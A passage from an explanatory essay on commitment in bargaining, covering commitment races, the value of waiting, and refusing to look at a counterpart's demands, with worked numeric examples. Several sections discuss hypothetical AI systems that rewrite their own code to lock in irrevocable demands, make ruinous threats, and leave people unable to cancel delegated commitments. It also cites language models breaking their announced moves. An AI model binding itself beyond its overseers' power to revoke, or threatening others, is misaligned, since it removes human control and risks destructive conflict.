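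The agent may still have a reason to commit if it thinks the counterpart will wait. In that case, attempting to commit brings 0.95 on average, compared with 0.5 for also waiting. With the cost of conflict at 0.2, attempting is better as long as the counterpart attempts less than about 79 per cent of the time. The threshold was only 25 per cent in the division of 100 units, where a successful commitment won 60 and left 40 for the other side. It is higher here because a successful commitment wins everything, and waiting gains little when a committed counterpart leaves nothing.

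### Why a smaller demand can be the stronger one

The comparison suggests that an early mover could improve its chances by claiming less than the whole surplus. In the table, whether the agent should wait depends on how much better it is for the agent to concede than to end in conflict. If a counterpart claimed only 0.9 of the surplus, an agent that conceded would get 0.1. Even with no cost of conflict, the agent would then expect 0.14 from waiting and about 0.10 from attempting to take everything, so it would do better to wait.

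The two sides in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model cannot use this restraint because they choose at the same time. If the agent waited, the counterpart would do better by claiming everything. The agent knows this, so it does not wait. As with Schelling's letters, a party benefits only if the other sees its demand before choosing.

Dutta makes a related criticism of the assumption that attempts to commit succeed with a fixed probability. In the 2008 model, a party whose attempt fails has to back down even if its opponent is also backing down. Dutta questions this, because a party with no cost of retreat would rather stick to its demand if it expected the other to yield. If success depends on what the parties choose after learning their costs, the size of each demand affects whether the other side's commitment holds.

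Dutta let the costs take any value in a range and assumed that both sides learn them almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. Conflict then disappears if both sides face the same cost, or if their costs are independent and tend to be high. Here, "tend to be high" means that a cost above any given level is at least as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution from zero to the size of the surplus. A larger demand leaves the opponent less to gain by conceding, so the opponent is more likely to hold out, and this deters both sides from demanding too much.

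In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), a bargainer that backs down incurs a penalty that grows with the amount it concedes. Suppose the counterpart has demanded 50 of the 100 units, and the penalty is half a unit for each unit conceded. If the agent demands 60, the counterpart has to concede 10 units, so it receives 40, loses 5 to the penalty and ends with 35. If the agent demands 80, the counterpart receives 20, loses 15 and ends with only 5, so it might as well hold out for another round.

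In this later model, the parties make new demands whenever both hold out. In some equilibria agreement is delayed, and the bargainers may start with extreme demands and then soften them. But "familiar" bargainers, whom Dutta defines as those who would renegotiate any plan that wasted surplus, agree at once. These results weaken the prediction that commitment devices lead almost inevitably to conflict. However, they apply to parties that understand each other's payoffs well. An agent unsure of its counterpart may not know how much it can demand before its counterpart refuses.

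The order of moves also affects who gains from a commitment. Miettinen and Perea studied bargainers who take turns making offers and can each commit to a minimum share before every round. The commitments lapse at the end of the round, and larger ones cost slightly more. If there is only one round and neither side gets anything without an agreement, the proposer would normally take almost everything. When both sides can commit, the responder does instead.

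The proposer has no use for a commitment, since it can offer whatever the responder requires and keep the rest. The responder knows this and commits to demanding the largest share the proposer would concede rather than lose the deal. Over many rounds the advantage is less extreme, but it still goes to the party that responds first rather than the one that makes the first offer. The parties agree immediately because only one of them has a reason to commit. An agent that will receive a take-it-or-leave-it offer therefore has more to gain from committing early than one that will make the offer.

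### Firms that invest before they know the market

Dixit and Pindyck's factory owner had no rival to influence. In an industry with few firms, a firm that builds a large factory early has paid for it whatever its rival does, so it will produce a lot. That lowers the price the rival can get for its own output, so the rival does better to build less. The firm must weigh this gain from building early against the option value of waiting.

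Spencer and Brander (1992), in *Pre-commitment and flexibility*, compared these two effects for a firm choosing whether to invest before or after it learns the level of demand. Ruble (2016) reports in *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty* that they found flexibility is worth more than first-mover advantage once demand is volatile enough. The firm should then give up the lead altogether.

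Ruble illustrates the trade-off with an example in which costs, rather than demand, are uncertain. Two firms sell the same product at a price of 1 minus their total output. A unit of capacity costs 0.5 today and will cost either 0.5 + a or 0.5 − a tomorrow, with equal probability. A firm that commits to its best early capacity expects a profit of 1/32, or about 0.031. If both firms wait, each expects (1 + 4a²)/36.

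The profit from waiting rises with a because a flexible firm builds more when capacity is cheap and less when it is expensive. Waiting earns about 0.029 at a = 0.1, so the firm should commit, and about 0.032 at a = 0.2, so it should wait. Committing and waiting are equally profitable when a is about 0.18.

In Maggi (1996), a firm can build part of its capacity early and add to it later. Ruble shows that some early investment is then worthwhile, provided that costs cannot rise so far that neither firm would produce. A bargainer could use a similar tactic by binding itself to a minimum share and leaving its final demand open. It would probably gain less than a firm does, because a minimum set slightly too high can cause conflict, while a little excess capacity reduces profit only slightly. In the division of 100 units, a minimum of 40 adds nothing to what the agent gets by waiting, and a minimum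 of 50 is already incompatible with a demand for 60.

Maggi's main finding was that two identical firms can end up in different roles, with one investing early and the other waiting to see how the market develops. Once one firm has committed to a large capacity, its rival has less to gain by doing the same, so it may as well stay flexible. Both would rather lead than follow, and nothing about the firms determines which will lead. If both expect to lead, they may both commit.

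*Investment timing under uncertainty in oligopoly* (Dewit and Leahy, 2006) shows that this result depends on how quickly a commitment becomes final. When firms can fix their capacity in a single step, both generally invest early if demand is fairly predictable and wait if it is very uncertain. In between, one leads and the other waits. Sony, for example, gained a leader's advantage over Philips because Philips decided to build an American compact-disc plant only after Sony's was running.

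But many investments take years to complete, and a firm can revise its plans in the meantime. Dewit and Leahy modelled this by letting each firm see whether its rival had chosen to invest early before either fixed its capacity. The leader-and-follower outcome then disappears, and either both firms invest early or both wait. They may invest early even when uncertainty would otherwise have made at least one of them wait.

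Dewit and Leahy explain the change by distinguishing an aggressive motive for committing (to lead a rival that waits) from a defensive one (to avoid following a rival that commits). An early investment can make a rival scale back its planned capacity, but it has no such effect once that capacity is fixed.

One example comes from an earlier study of the titanium dioxide industry, where a typical plant needed at least four years to go from decision to start-up. Du Pont had begun a large expansion. Before it was complete, its rival Kerr-McGee announced its own investment, and Du Pont reduced its planned capacity. An agent in bargaining could similarly benefit from committing after its counterpart has started to commit, as long as the counterpart can still change its demand. Once that demand is final, the same move leads to conflict.

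The defensive motive can leave both firms worse off. When uncertainty is low, each firm does best if it alone invests early, and it does better if both wait than if both invest early. But each invests early whatever it expects the other to do, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In all these models, the uncertainty is about the market. Each firm knows its rival's costs and can work out how the rival will respond, and the rival always reduces its output when that is profitable. The models' volatility thresholds are therefore of little use in judging how confident an agent must be that its counterpart will give way. The models still support the more general point that the strategic value of commitment can exceed the option value of waiting, even for an agent that expects to learn something useful.

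Ellingsen's *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* finds a similar effect of uncertainty in bargaining itself. When the size of the surplus is certain, evolution favours bargainers who accept half or more and reject anything less. When the size is less certain, more flexible bargainers also tend to survive. A firm demand for half can thus succeed in a population that has adapted to it, but an agent meeting an unfamiliar counterpart cannot assume that the counterpart has adapted in this way.

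### Conditions that favour early commitment

A self-interested agent has a stronger case for committing early to the extent that:

- It has good evidence that few counterparts have already committed. With the payoffs in the division of 100 units, the limit is a quarter, or one in seven if waiting would bring an even split from the rest.
- The counterpart will learn of the commitment while it can still change its own demand.
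- The demand leaves the counterpart clearly better off giving way than holding out.
- Conflict is not much worse for the agent than accepting the terms it would get by waiting.
- The agent's commitment is likely to hold, and the counterpart is unlikely to make one of its own.
- The agent would otherwise have to accept poor terms, for example because the counterpart makes a final offer and the agent can only respond.
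- The agent already knows roughly how much there is to divide, so further information would seldom change its demand.

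## How a race to commit changes the calculation

The first of these conditions is the hardest to check, because how many counterparts have already committed depends on how they decide when to commit, the same question the agent faces. The more of them commit early, the more dangerous early commitment becomes for everyone. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that some agents would rush to commit anyway. They would be in a commitment race, where each wants to commit before the other although both would gain if both waited.

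### Why each agent wants to be first

Kokotajlo's argument concerns consequentialists, a word he uses narrowly for agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about. Suppose such an agent learns that its counterpart has bound itself to demanding 60 of the 100 units. It can take 40 or lose 20, so it takes 40, even if the counterpart created this choice on purpose. Kokotajlo therefore calls these agents cowards. He also calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating.

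Two such agents can predict each other's behavior. Each gains if the other learns of its commitment while still free to choose, and loses if it learns of the other's commitment first. But each also needs time to study the other and work out a wise demand. Kokotajlo expects agents to weigh these motives and still commit much sooner, and with less knowledge and thought, than would be best for them as a group.

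He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or take the larger share of a pot that grows with each pass. Both gain if they keep passing for a while, but each would rather take the larger share just before the other does. Players who reason backwards from the last turn therefore end the game on the first.

This reasoning can fail when reputation matters. A child who expects that giving up his lunch money today will lead to more bullying tomorrow has a reason to refuse, even if he cares only about consequences. Kokotajlo accepts that such effects dominate in most ordinary dealings. His argument applies when the stakes are high enough, or the reputational effects weak enough, that giving in still looks better.

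### What "first" means

Which commitment comes "first" here depends on when the other agent learns of it, not on clock time. Kokotajlo pictures each agent learning about the other on its own timeline and giving way to whatever commitments it has learned of by the time it chooses. Suppose one AI locks in a demand on Monday, and its counterpart locks in its own on Wednesday without checking what the first AI did. The Monday commitment came earlier but had no influence. If the counterpart had instead predicted on Sunday what the first AI would do and planned around it, the first AI would have influenced the counterpart's choice before making any commitment.

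An agent can therefore lose the race by learning too much too early. This is one reason some writers recommend that an agent avoid looking at its counterpart's commitments, or become updateless, which Kokotajlo likens to making many commitments at once.

The counterpart also has to recognise a commitment as one. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models announced their intended moves before acting in repeated games. Some models treated the announcements as binding, while others treated them as cheap talk (statements nobody has to honour). This difference produced payoff gaps that appeared at the start and lasted all ten rounds. The models were free to break their word, so the experiment provides little evidence about enforceable commitments. It does suggest that an agent could believe it had moved first when its counterpart didn't consider the announcement binding.

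### Two AIs that both mean to be fair

Commitments can be incompatible even if neither side sets out to take more than its fair share. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and discover that their standards differ, and their commitments lock them into war.

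The Nash solution is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Both solutions give the same result in a simple division of 100 units, but they can differ if the sides are not alike. Suppose one AI can use all 100 units, the other has no use for more than 50, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution gives each 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of its maximum, which is about 67 for the first AI and 33 for the second.

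If the first AI has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard and the second to Nash's, they demand 67 and 50, and each regards the other as a bully. If the standards were swapped, they would demand 50 and 33, leaving some units unclaimed. Both standards have respectable arguments behind them, so an AI could adopt either without making an obvious mistake, but it should not commit irrevocably to punishing departures from its standard before finding out which one others use.

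### The race in the division of 100 units

To see how much damage a race might do, suppose the agent and its counterpart are alike, and each must choose whether to commit to 60 or wait, without seeing the other's choice. If both commit, each loses 20. If only one commits, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If neither commits, each gets 50.

As in Myerson's game of two claimants, there are two equilibria in which one side commits and the other gives way, and a third in which each binds itself with a probability p that leaves the other indifferent:

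60 − 80p = 50 − 10p

These expected payoffs from binding and from waiting, found earlier, are equal when p is 1/7. Both sides then bind in 1 case out of 49, so conflict occurs about 2 per cent of the time and each side expects about 48.6 units. Each expects less than 50 only because of these conflicts, since a commitment by one side alone just moves units from one side to the other.

Larger demands make the race much more harmful. If the available commitment is a demand for d units, where d is between 50 and 100, each side commits with probability (d − 50)/70.

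| Demand | Chance that each side binds itself | Chance of conflict | Each side's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1/7 | 2% | 48.6 |
| 80 | 3/7 | 18% | 37.1 |
| 100 | 5/7 | 51% | 14.3 |

Building on a result by Ellingsen and Miettinen, Pei (2025) shows in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* that players in a single round of bargaining who can either stay flexible or commit at a small cost will never commit to less than the whole surplus. The same reasoning applies to the 100 units here, so neither side would stop at 60. Against a counterpart that waits, binding to 60 brings 60, while a gamble that binds to 100 six times in ten and otherwise waits brings 80 on average. Against a counterpart bound to 60, binding to 60 brings −20, while the gamble brings 4 on average.

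The gamble pays because an uncommitted counterpart would give up all 100 units to avoid losing 20. Many counterparts would refuse such terms, and an agent that expected refusal would demand less, so the last row of the table is closer to a worst case than to a forecast. The harm done by a race depends heavily on how much each side expects the other to concede.

### What the race does to the value of waiting

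The earlier calculations assumed that the mix of counterparts doesn't depend on the agent. In a race, the chance that the counterpart has bound itself depends on what the counterpart expects the agent to do. Anything that makes early commitment more attractive to the agent, such as a larger demand that the other side would still accept, also makes it more attractive to the counterpart, which raises the risk of conflict.

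In the mixed equilibrium, these effects cancel exactly, so waiting and committing are worth the same. With the demand of 60, an agent that could learn whether its counterpart was bound, and still commit first if it was not, would expect about 57.1, compared with 48.6 from binding itself blindly. The information is therefore worth about 8.6. But an agent that waits gets 50 instead of 60 from each uncommitted counterpart, and six-sevenths of counterparts are uncommitted, so the influence it gives up is also worth about 8.6.

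This balance depends on each side correctly judging how likely the other is to commit, which an agent unsure of its counterpart cannot be expected to do. An agent that believes Kokotajlo is right about how counterparts behave has a reason to wait, since waiting is justified if it sees even slightly more than a 14 per cent chance that its counterpart has already rushed into a commitment.

### Leaving the race alone or by agreement

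A single agent can therefore sometimes gain by leaving a race to commit. It needs no promise from a counterpart that has probably committed already, because it gains by waiting whether or not anyone else waits. This holds as long as the agent's waiting does not prompt its counterpart to commit. A counterpart that has not yet committed and sees that the agent will wait can safely commit to 60, leaving the agent with 40.

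In other races, an agent that waits alone only loses. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's game with unreliable commitments, if conflict is no worse than conceding everything, each side does better by attempting to commit, no matter what it expects the other to do. Both would be better off if both stayed flexible, but that would require an agreement they could enforce.

The division of 100 units can be a race of this second kind when the counterpart is unlikely to have committed. An agreement to wait would give each side about 1.4 units more than the mixed equilibrium with demands of 60, and about 13 more with demands of 80. But each side would gain by secretly breaking the agreement, since a side that bound itself to 80 while the other kept its word would get 80 instead of 50. Larger demands increase both the gain from an agreement and the temptation to cheat. A promise to wait would not be enough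 on its own, which is why some writers have proposed protocols that slow commitments down.

### Commitments that cross

Verification lag, the delay between one side's commitment and the other's being able to see it, makes it more realistic to assume that agents choose without seeing what the other side has done. Without that delay, they could watch each other and give way in time. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's case, two AIs both lock in a demand for 60 per cent. This can happen even if neither is reckless or badly informed about the other's preferences, as long as each commits before the other's commitment becomes visible.

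Suppose each AI is equally likely to lock in its demand at any moment over ten days, and gives way if it sees that the other has done so first. If each takes a day to see the other's commitment, both will lock in about 19 per cent of the time. If each takes an hour, this will happen less than 1 per cent of the time. Faster verification would prevent most conflicts between AIs that commit at scattered times. In a race, however, both want to lock in as soon as the ten days begin. If they do so at the same moment, even a very short delay in verification leads to conflict.

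The lag also limits what an agent can learn by waiting. If it sees no commitment, it knows only that the counterpart was uncommitted one lag ago. It may then commit to 60, believing the counterpart is still uncommitted, and find that the counterpart had done the same a moment earlier.

The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that the problem would be solved if each AI demanded 60 per cent unless it verified that the other had made an incompatible commitment. A counterpart that knows the demand will be withdrawn under pressure has a reason to apply pressure, so an AI that foresees this may prefer to keep its demand unconditional. In the 100-unit example, an agent with a revocable demand for 60 would get 40 against any counterpart firmly committed to 60, the same as if it had waited.

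### Would capable agents avoid the race?

Kokotajlo argues that an advanced AI might not see the disaster coming in time to choose a better commitment, because the pressure to commit early applies before it has finished thinking. At that point, it may not yet be as wise as its critics in every relevant way. Even an AI wiser than people could make mistakes that nobody has anticipated.

A second reply follows from the calculation above. In the mixed equilibrium, both sides know exactly how likely conflict is, and they still risk it because each expects to do no better by waiting. Foresight helps an agent avoid a conflict it can predict with confidence, but two similar agents cannot use it to determine which of them should give way.

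In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he finds several common arguments for this unconvincing and overconfident. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* makes the stronger claim that people cannot safely leave the problem to AI systems, and that developers are better placed to coordinate a solution than the more far-sighted agents that succeed them. If the danger comes from early commitments by systems or owners that have not thought enough, the competence of later systems is only limited reassurance.

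### Would AI systems fight more than people do?

Kokotajlo offers several reasons why AI systems might carry out ruinous threats, even though people seldom do. An AI might easily bind itself by altering its code. Some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than any person. They may also care less about their reputations, if a single threat can do enough damage or if they don't expect to meet many powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness. And people do make brutal threats and fight destructive wars, especially where no authority can restrain them.

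Reputation matters because repeated dealings can make bargainers more moderate. Pei also studied players who bargain over a new surplus in every period. If both stay flexible, they divide it as they did the last time they avoided conflict, so a concession sets a precedent for later periods. When players are patient and give up little by committing, there are equilibria in which both commit to half in almost every period. A player who conceded everything once would face worse terms afterwards, so both sides have a reason to hold out for an even split.

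The result shows that committed bargainers can reach fair outcomes without an outside authority, although the same model also has wasteful equilibria. It offers little protection to two AIs that divide a large resource once and for all, because there is no later round in which a precedent could matter.

A race could also strengthen people's incentive to delegate commitments to AI agents and give up the power to cancel them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns of this in settings where other actors can make incompatible commitments.

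Kokotajlo also considers the objection that an AI foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other bad arguments and so be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hopes this is true but would not rely on it. An agent could well be skilled at most things and still handle this situation badly, since ordinary tasks give it little practice. Kokotajlo is not certain that races are a big problem and does not claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome.

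### Is the race a technical problem?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, offers a more ambitious reply ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). It mostly concerns agents that learn about each other through simulation, and it denies that they are under any real time pressure. An agent has to commit before it simulates its counterpart and reads the counterpart's commitment, but it controls when it runs that simulation. Its only other deadline is the point at which it has spent so much computation on its decision that others can no longer simulate it. Until then, it can think about its demand for as long as it likes.

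The author also proposed graded penalties, so that a small overlap between demands would not end in disaster. Suppose each side commits to taking 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, and then destroys a further half a per cent for every 1 per cent by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent. The second penalty is meant to deter gambling. Without it, a side could demand 70 per cent in the hope of meeting a timid counterpart, and against one committed to 51 it would still get 49, as much as any smaller demand could have won.

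Under the same rule, two demands of 60 would leave each side with 20 of the 100 units instead of a loss of 20. But a milder conflict also makes early commitment more tempting. If each side could still choose between binding itself to 60 and waiting, each would bind itself with probability 1/3, up from 1/7, and its expected payoff would fall from about 48.6 units to 46.7. Graded penalties thus leave both sides slightly worse off if they predict each other correctly. They help when the sides predict each other badly, as two agents with different ideas of fairness might, because they limit the loss from a mistake.

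Within days, the author lost confidence in the argument about time pressure. On 13 April the author put the chance that the solution works at 75 per cent, noting that an agent might accidentally imagine its counterpart accurately enough to be influenced before committing. On 16 April the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. Suppose an agent generally refuses to give way to early commitments, but makes an exception for counterparts that committed before they could have foreseen the exception. Giving way to them avoids a conflict without encouraging more early commitments, since these counterparts did not know the agent would give way. Every agent then has a reason to make the exception, so a counterpart that commits early and in ignorance still wins, and the race to commit may return.

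A commenter on the same post defended a different solution, in which an agent can refuse unfair terms, even if it then gets nothing, to punish the counterpart's earlier decision to become immovable. In the 100-unit example, if an uncommitted agent refused a demand for 60 one time in eight, the counterpart would average 50 units from making that demand, no more than from an even split. The agent would average 7.5 units less per encounter than if it always gave way.

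Refusing is worth the loss only if expecting a refusal deters enough counterparts from committing. It will not deter a counterpart that is too simple to predict the agent, or one that committed without considering how others would respond. The commenter replied that if agents profit from posing as simple and immovable, others will learn to suspect any agent that seems simple and immovable. The author came to think this might be a better account than the original, since even a simple mind might share some of the reasoning behind a more complex agent's refusal. The author remained unsure, however, that races to commit end fairly.

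## The case for not looking at the other side's commitments

An agent that waits to commit expects to benefit from what it will learn about its counterpart. But a counterpart that expects the agent to look at its commitments may demand more, and the agent may then do better by not looking.

### When information hurts the player who has it

Free information can hurt a player whose counterpart knows what that player will see, though it cannot hurt someone deciding alone. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of two firms that make the same product.

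Suppose that two firms produce at no cost and the price is 1 minus their total output. If they choose their outputs at the same time, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9, or about 0.111. If one firm instead sees the other's output before choosing its own, the firm that moves first produces 1/2 and earns 0.125. The second firm's most profitable reply is to produce 1/4, which earns it 0.0625, or 44 per cent less than it earned when they chose at the same time.

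The second firm would like to announce that it will ignore what it sees and produce 1/3 as before. But once the first firm has produced 1/2, producing 1/3 would cut the second firm's profit further, to about 0.056. The first firm knows this, so it has no reason to believe the announcement.

Bertschinger and colleagues also studied a simplified version of the game in which the second player observes the first through a noisy channel. Slightly reducing the noise could help or harm the second player, depending on how noisy the channel was to begin with.

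A counterpart can also respond by playing safe. In *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020), one player can pay for a chance to learn the other's move. In one of the games, when this information is cheap, the other player uses a safe strategy more often to avoid exploitation, and the informed player earns less. The informed player would rather commit to ignoring the information, but cannot ignore it after learning it.

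Chicken, the standard model of a bargaining dispute, is a game in which knowledge does this kind of harm. If one driver can foresee the other's move, and the other knows it, the other drives straight and the first has to swerve. Steven Brams called this the paradox of omniscience. There are 78 structurally different games in which two players have two moves each and strictly rank the four outcomes. *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* lists only six, including Chicken, in which one player's omniscience, together with the other's awareness of it, is what guarantees the other its best outcome at the omniscient player's expense.

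### Why looking invites a higher demand

The best choice given what an agent knows when it chooses (ex ante) may differ from the best choice once its uncertainty is resolved (ex post), as *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out. If an agent sees that its counterpart has committed to taking 60 of the 100 units, its best choice ex post is to take 40. But looking first and taking whatever is left may not be the best policy ex ante, because the counterpart can anticipate it.

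In mid-2026, DiGiovanni described how this problem could keep two AI systems, Alice and Bob, from making compatible demands. Both can bind themselves credibly to conditional programs, and neither has private information. Suppose Alice registers her program on a server that both trust, and Bob can read it before he chooses his own. Reading it would make a clash much less likely. But Alice can foresee this, so she has a reason to add a clause that demands more if Bob opened the server before committing. She reasons that he probably looked so that he could fit his demand to hers, which is some evidence that he will concede.

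Bob therefore has to choose between a safe but poorer deal and a better one he might not get. He may prefer to commit without looking, depending on his values, his tolerance for risk and how he expects to fare in a conflict.

Bob might instead commit blindly to a program that starts with an ambitious demand, checks whether it clashes with Alice's, and lowers it if so. But Alice has a reason to demand more from any program that backs down when it finds a clash, so Bob has only moved the problem from his own decision into his program. Some forms of renegotiation avoid this problem because they give nothing to a counterpart that raised its demand to exploit them. Alice and Bob also cannot rely on reasoning alike, because two agents with the same decision theory can still model the same bargain differently.

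DiGiovanni's argument shows only that an agent can have an incentive not to resolve its uncertainty before it commits. This incentive gives him a further reason to doubt that AI bargainers will reach a Nash equilibrium, since an agent that learned enough about its counterpart to reach one might end up in an equilibrium that is worse for it. He does not conclude that conflict is inevitable or that risking it is rational.

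### What the penalty does to the value of waiting

The penalty for looking can reverse the result of the three-type calculation, in which the agent got 42 units on average by waiting and 40 by demanding 40 early. Suppose that counterparts bound to 60 have a clause that raises their demand to 80 if the agent looked, and that responsive counterparts also demand 80 from an agent that looked. Counterparts bound to 50 demand 50 either way. The agent still loses 20 units in a conflict, so when it faces a demand for 80, it accepts the remaining 20.

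| Agent's choice | Counterpart committed to 60 (20%) | Counterpart committed to 50 (20%) | Responsive counterpart (60%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, no penalty | 40 | 50 | 40 | 8 + 10 + 24 = 42 |
| Wait, only responsive counterparts penalise | 40 | 50 | 20 | 8 + 10 + 12 = 30 |
| Wait, both kinds penalise | 20 | 50 | 20 | 4 + 10 + 12 = 26 |
| Bind early to 40 without looking | 40 | 40 | 40 | 8 + 8 + 24 = 40 |

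With the full penalty, waiting brings 26, less than any of the three early commitments. Even the reckless demand for 60 brought 28. The agent still avoids every conflict by waiting, but it gives up 20 units in four cases out of five.

The second row matters because a counterpart that has bound itself to a flat demand of 60, like the author of one of Schelling's letters, cannot raise it. Only a counterpart that has a suitable clause or has not yet committed can penalise the agent. But uncommitted counterparts are the majority in this example, and their penalty alone reduces the agent's result to 30.

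A much smaller penalty would also be enough. If both kinds of counterpart demanded 63 from an agent that looked, the agent would expect 39.6 from waiting and should commit to demanding 40 instead. If the penalty is a demand for 80 but only some of these counterparts impose it, waiting becomes worse than the early demand for 40 once more than one in eight do. The case for waiting is stronger if responsive counterparts would otherwise split evenly. Waiting is then worth 48 if none of them impose the penalty, and the agent should stop looking only if more than about 36 per cent do.

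### What a counterpart risks by demanding more

A counterpart can impose this penalty safely only if it is confident that the agent will give way. Suppose an agent that looked would certainly accept a demand for 60. By demanding 80 instead, the counterpart gains 20 if the agent gives way and loses 80 if it doesn't. The higher demand is better for the counterpart only if more than 80 per cent of the agents that look would accept it.

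*Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) reports an experiment that shows how people treat a partner who looks at their demand. In each of 15 rounds, two players divided 100 points, and both got nothing if their demands totalled more than 100. The second player first decided whether to see the first player's demand before making their own. In one version, with 72 participants, the first player learned of this decision before making a demand.

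First players demanded an average of 63 points when the second player had chosen to look and 50 when the second player had refused. After a refusal, each player demanded exactly 50 almost 90% of the time. Second players earned an average of 46 points per round when they refused to look and 31 when they looked.

The first players gained nothing from their higher demands. They averaged 46 points whether or not their partners looked, because partners who saw a large demand often refused it. In another version, in which second players always saw the demand, about 22 per cent refused a demand for 65 points, and 70 per cent refused a demand for 80. First players who demanded 65 earned an average of about 51 points, barely more than an even split, and those who demanded 80 earned about 24.

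People who refused earned less as a result, and Poulsen and Roos attribute their refusals to a concern for fairness. An agent that cares only about its own share and that nobody will meet again would accept 20 units rather than lose 20. A counterpart that knows it faces such an agent can demand 80 with little risk. The penalty is therefore most dangerous to the purely self-interested agent, for whom the case for waiting was made.

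Looking is also weaker evidence that an agent is ready to concede if agents have other reasons to look. Alice learns little from an agent reading her program if it routinely reads every program on the server, but she learns a good deal if most agents that look are cautious ones hoping to avoid conflict.

The agent can try to limit the penalty by publicly binding itself, before it looks, to accept no less than 40. A counterpart that has not yet fixed its terms then has no reason to demand 80, since that would only cause conflict. If only responsive counterparts would have imposed the penalty, this minimum restores the agent's expected result to 42. But it does not deter a counterpart already bound by a clause to demand 80 from anyone who looks. Against such a counterpart, the agent now loses 20 units instead of gaining 20. If every counterpart committed to 60 has such a clause, the agent expects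 30 with the minimum, 26 without it, and 40 if it demands 40 without looking.

### Hiding the look

If the penalty depends on the counterpart seeing that the agent looked, the agent might try to look in secret. Poulsen and Roos tested this in a version with 44 participants, in which first players did not learn whether their partners had chosen to see the demand. As theory predicts, second players did better by looking, earning an average of 34 points compared with 21 for those who didn't look. By the later rounds, about 90 per cent looked.

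Secrecy did not protect second players from high demands. First players demanded 60 points on average, presumably because they expected their partners to look, and 63 when they knew that their partners would see the demand. An agent that hides its looking may therefore face almost the same terms as one that looks openly. Second players who could show that they had not looked did best.

An AI system might find it hard to show that it has not learned the other side's commitments. A trusted server can record that nobody opened a file, but the agent could have learned the file's contents elsewhere. The agent can also learn what a counterpart is likely to demand by thinking carefully about it, which Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, describes as a very coarse simulation of the other player. Even if the counterpart could confirm that the agent received no message, it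 would have more trouble confirming that the agent had not worked out what the message said.

The advantage of ignorance is also easy to miss. In the version where their choice was public, fewer than 40 per cent of second players initially refused to look, but more than 85 per cent refused by the end, after seeing how much more refusing earned them. In a more recent experiment, Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, let paired players decline free information about which of two games they were in, and told each player what the other had decided. Players recognised that giving up the information could make their partners more cooperative. The experiment concerned facts about the game rather than a partner's commitments, so it supports the general principle more than its use in bargaining.

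### Closing the channel

Refusing to look can deter the other side from committing, as well as avoid a penalty. In his model of AI bargaining, DiGiovanni gives an example in which Alice wants to adopt a sophisticated program but cannot yet commit to it credibly. In the meantime, Bob might lock in a high demand that is incompatible with her program, but he would want to do so only if he expected his commitment to influence her. She might therefore close the channel through which she would learn of his commitment until she can bind herself to the program she wants.

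This works only on counterparts that have not yet committed and can see that the channel is closed. Suppose that the agent in the three-type example closes its channel and binds itself to 50. If none of the counterparts committed to 60 change their behaviour, it expects 36, as it did before from an early demand for 50. Now suppose that a share f of those counterparts would have demanded only 50 had they known that the agent would not see their commitment. The agent's expected result becomes

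36 + 14f

This is more than the 40 the agent would get from a modest early demand if f is above 2/7 (about 29 per cent), and more than the 42 from waiting without a penalty if f is above 3/7 (about 43 per cent). Closing the channel is a poor choice for an agent whose counterparts have mostly committed already, because it can no longer deter them and it gives up the chance to avoid a clash.

DiGiovanni also notes that Bob might close his own channel for the same reason. Each then has to choose a demand without seeing or influencing the other's. Poulsen and Roos's participants were in a similar position when the second player refused to look, but the first player always knew of the refusal in time, and both players had an obvious demand to settle on. Two AIs with different ideas of a fair division might not have one.

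An agent that ignores one kind of message from its counterpart need not ignore every kind. DiGiovanni considers a Bob who thinks he has to move first and so ignores all messages from Alice, even an offer to make conflict less harmful to both of them. He finds this reasoning unconvincing unless Bob has a specific reason to expect worse terms after reading that kind of message. Alice's demands are separate information from her willingness to accept a less destructive form of conflict, and she may have a motive to penalise Bob only for learning her demands.

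### Deciding later as if one had committed earlier

Some writers think a well-designed agent would never have to avoid information. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it received certain information, even after receiving it. Soto illustrates this with a bet on a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, someone asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the same person pays the agent $1,000, but only if they predicted that the agent would pay after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. An ordinary agent that sees heads refuses to pay because it has nothing left to gain. An updateless agent pays because paying was part of the best policy before the toss.

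An updateless agent could see that its counterpart has committed to 60 and still demand 50, if that was the best policy before it looked. A counterpart that knew this would gain nothing by raising its demand because the agent had looked. In a comment on Soto's essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to describing updateless agents as afraid of information. In his view, they can learn anything safely because they react to it as their earlier selves would have wanted. He allows an exception where another agent punishes them for learning, but argues that such an agent would have to lose something by doing so.

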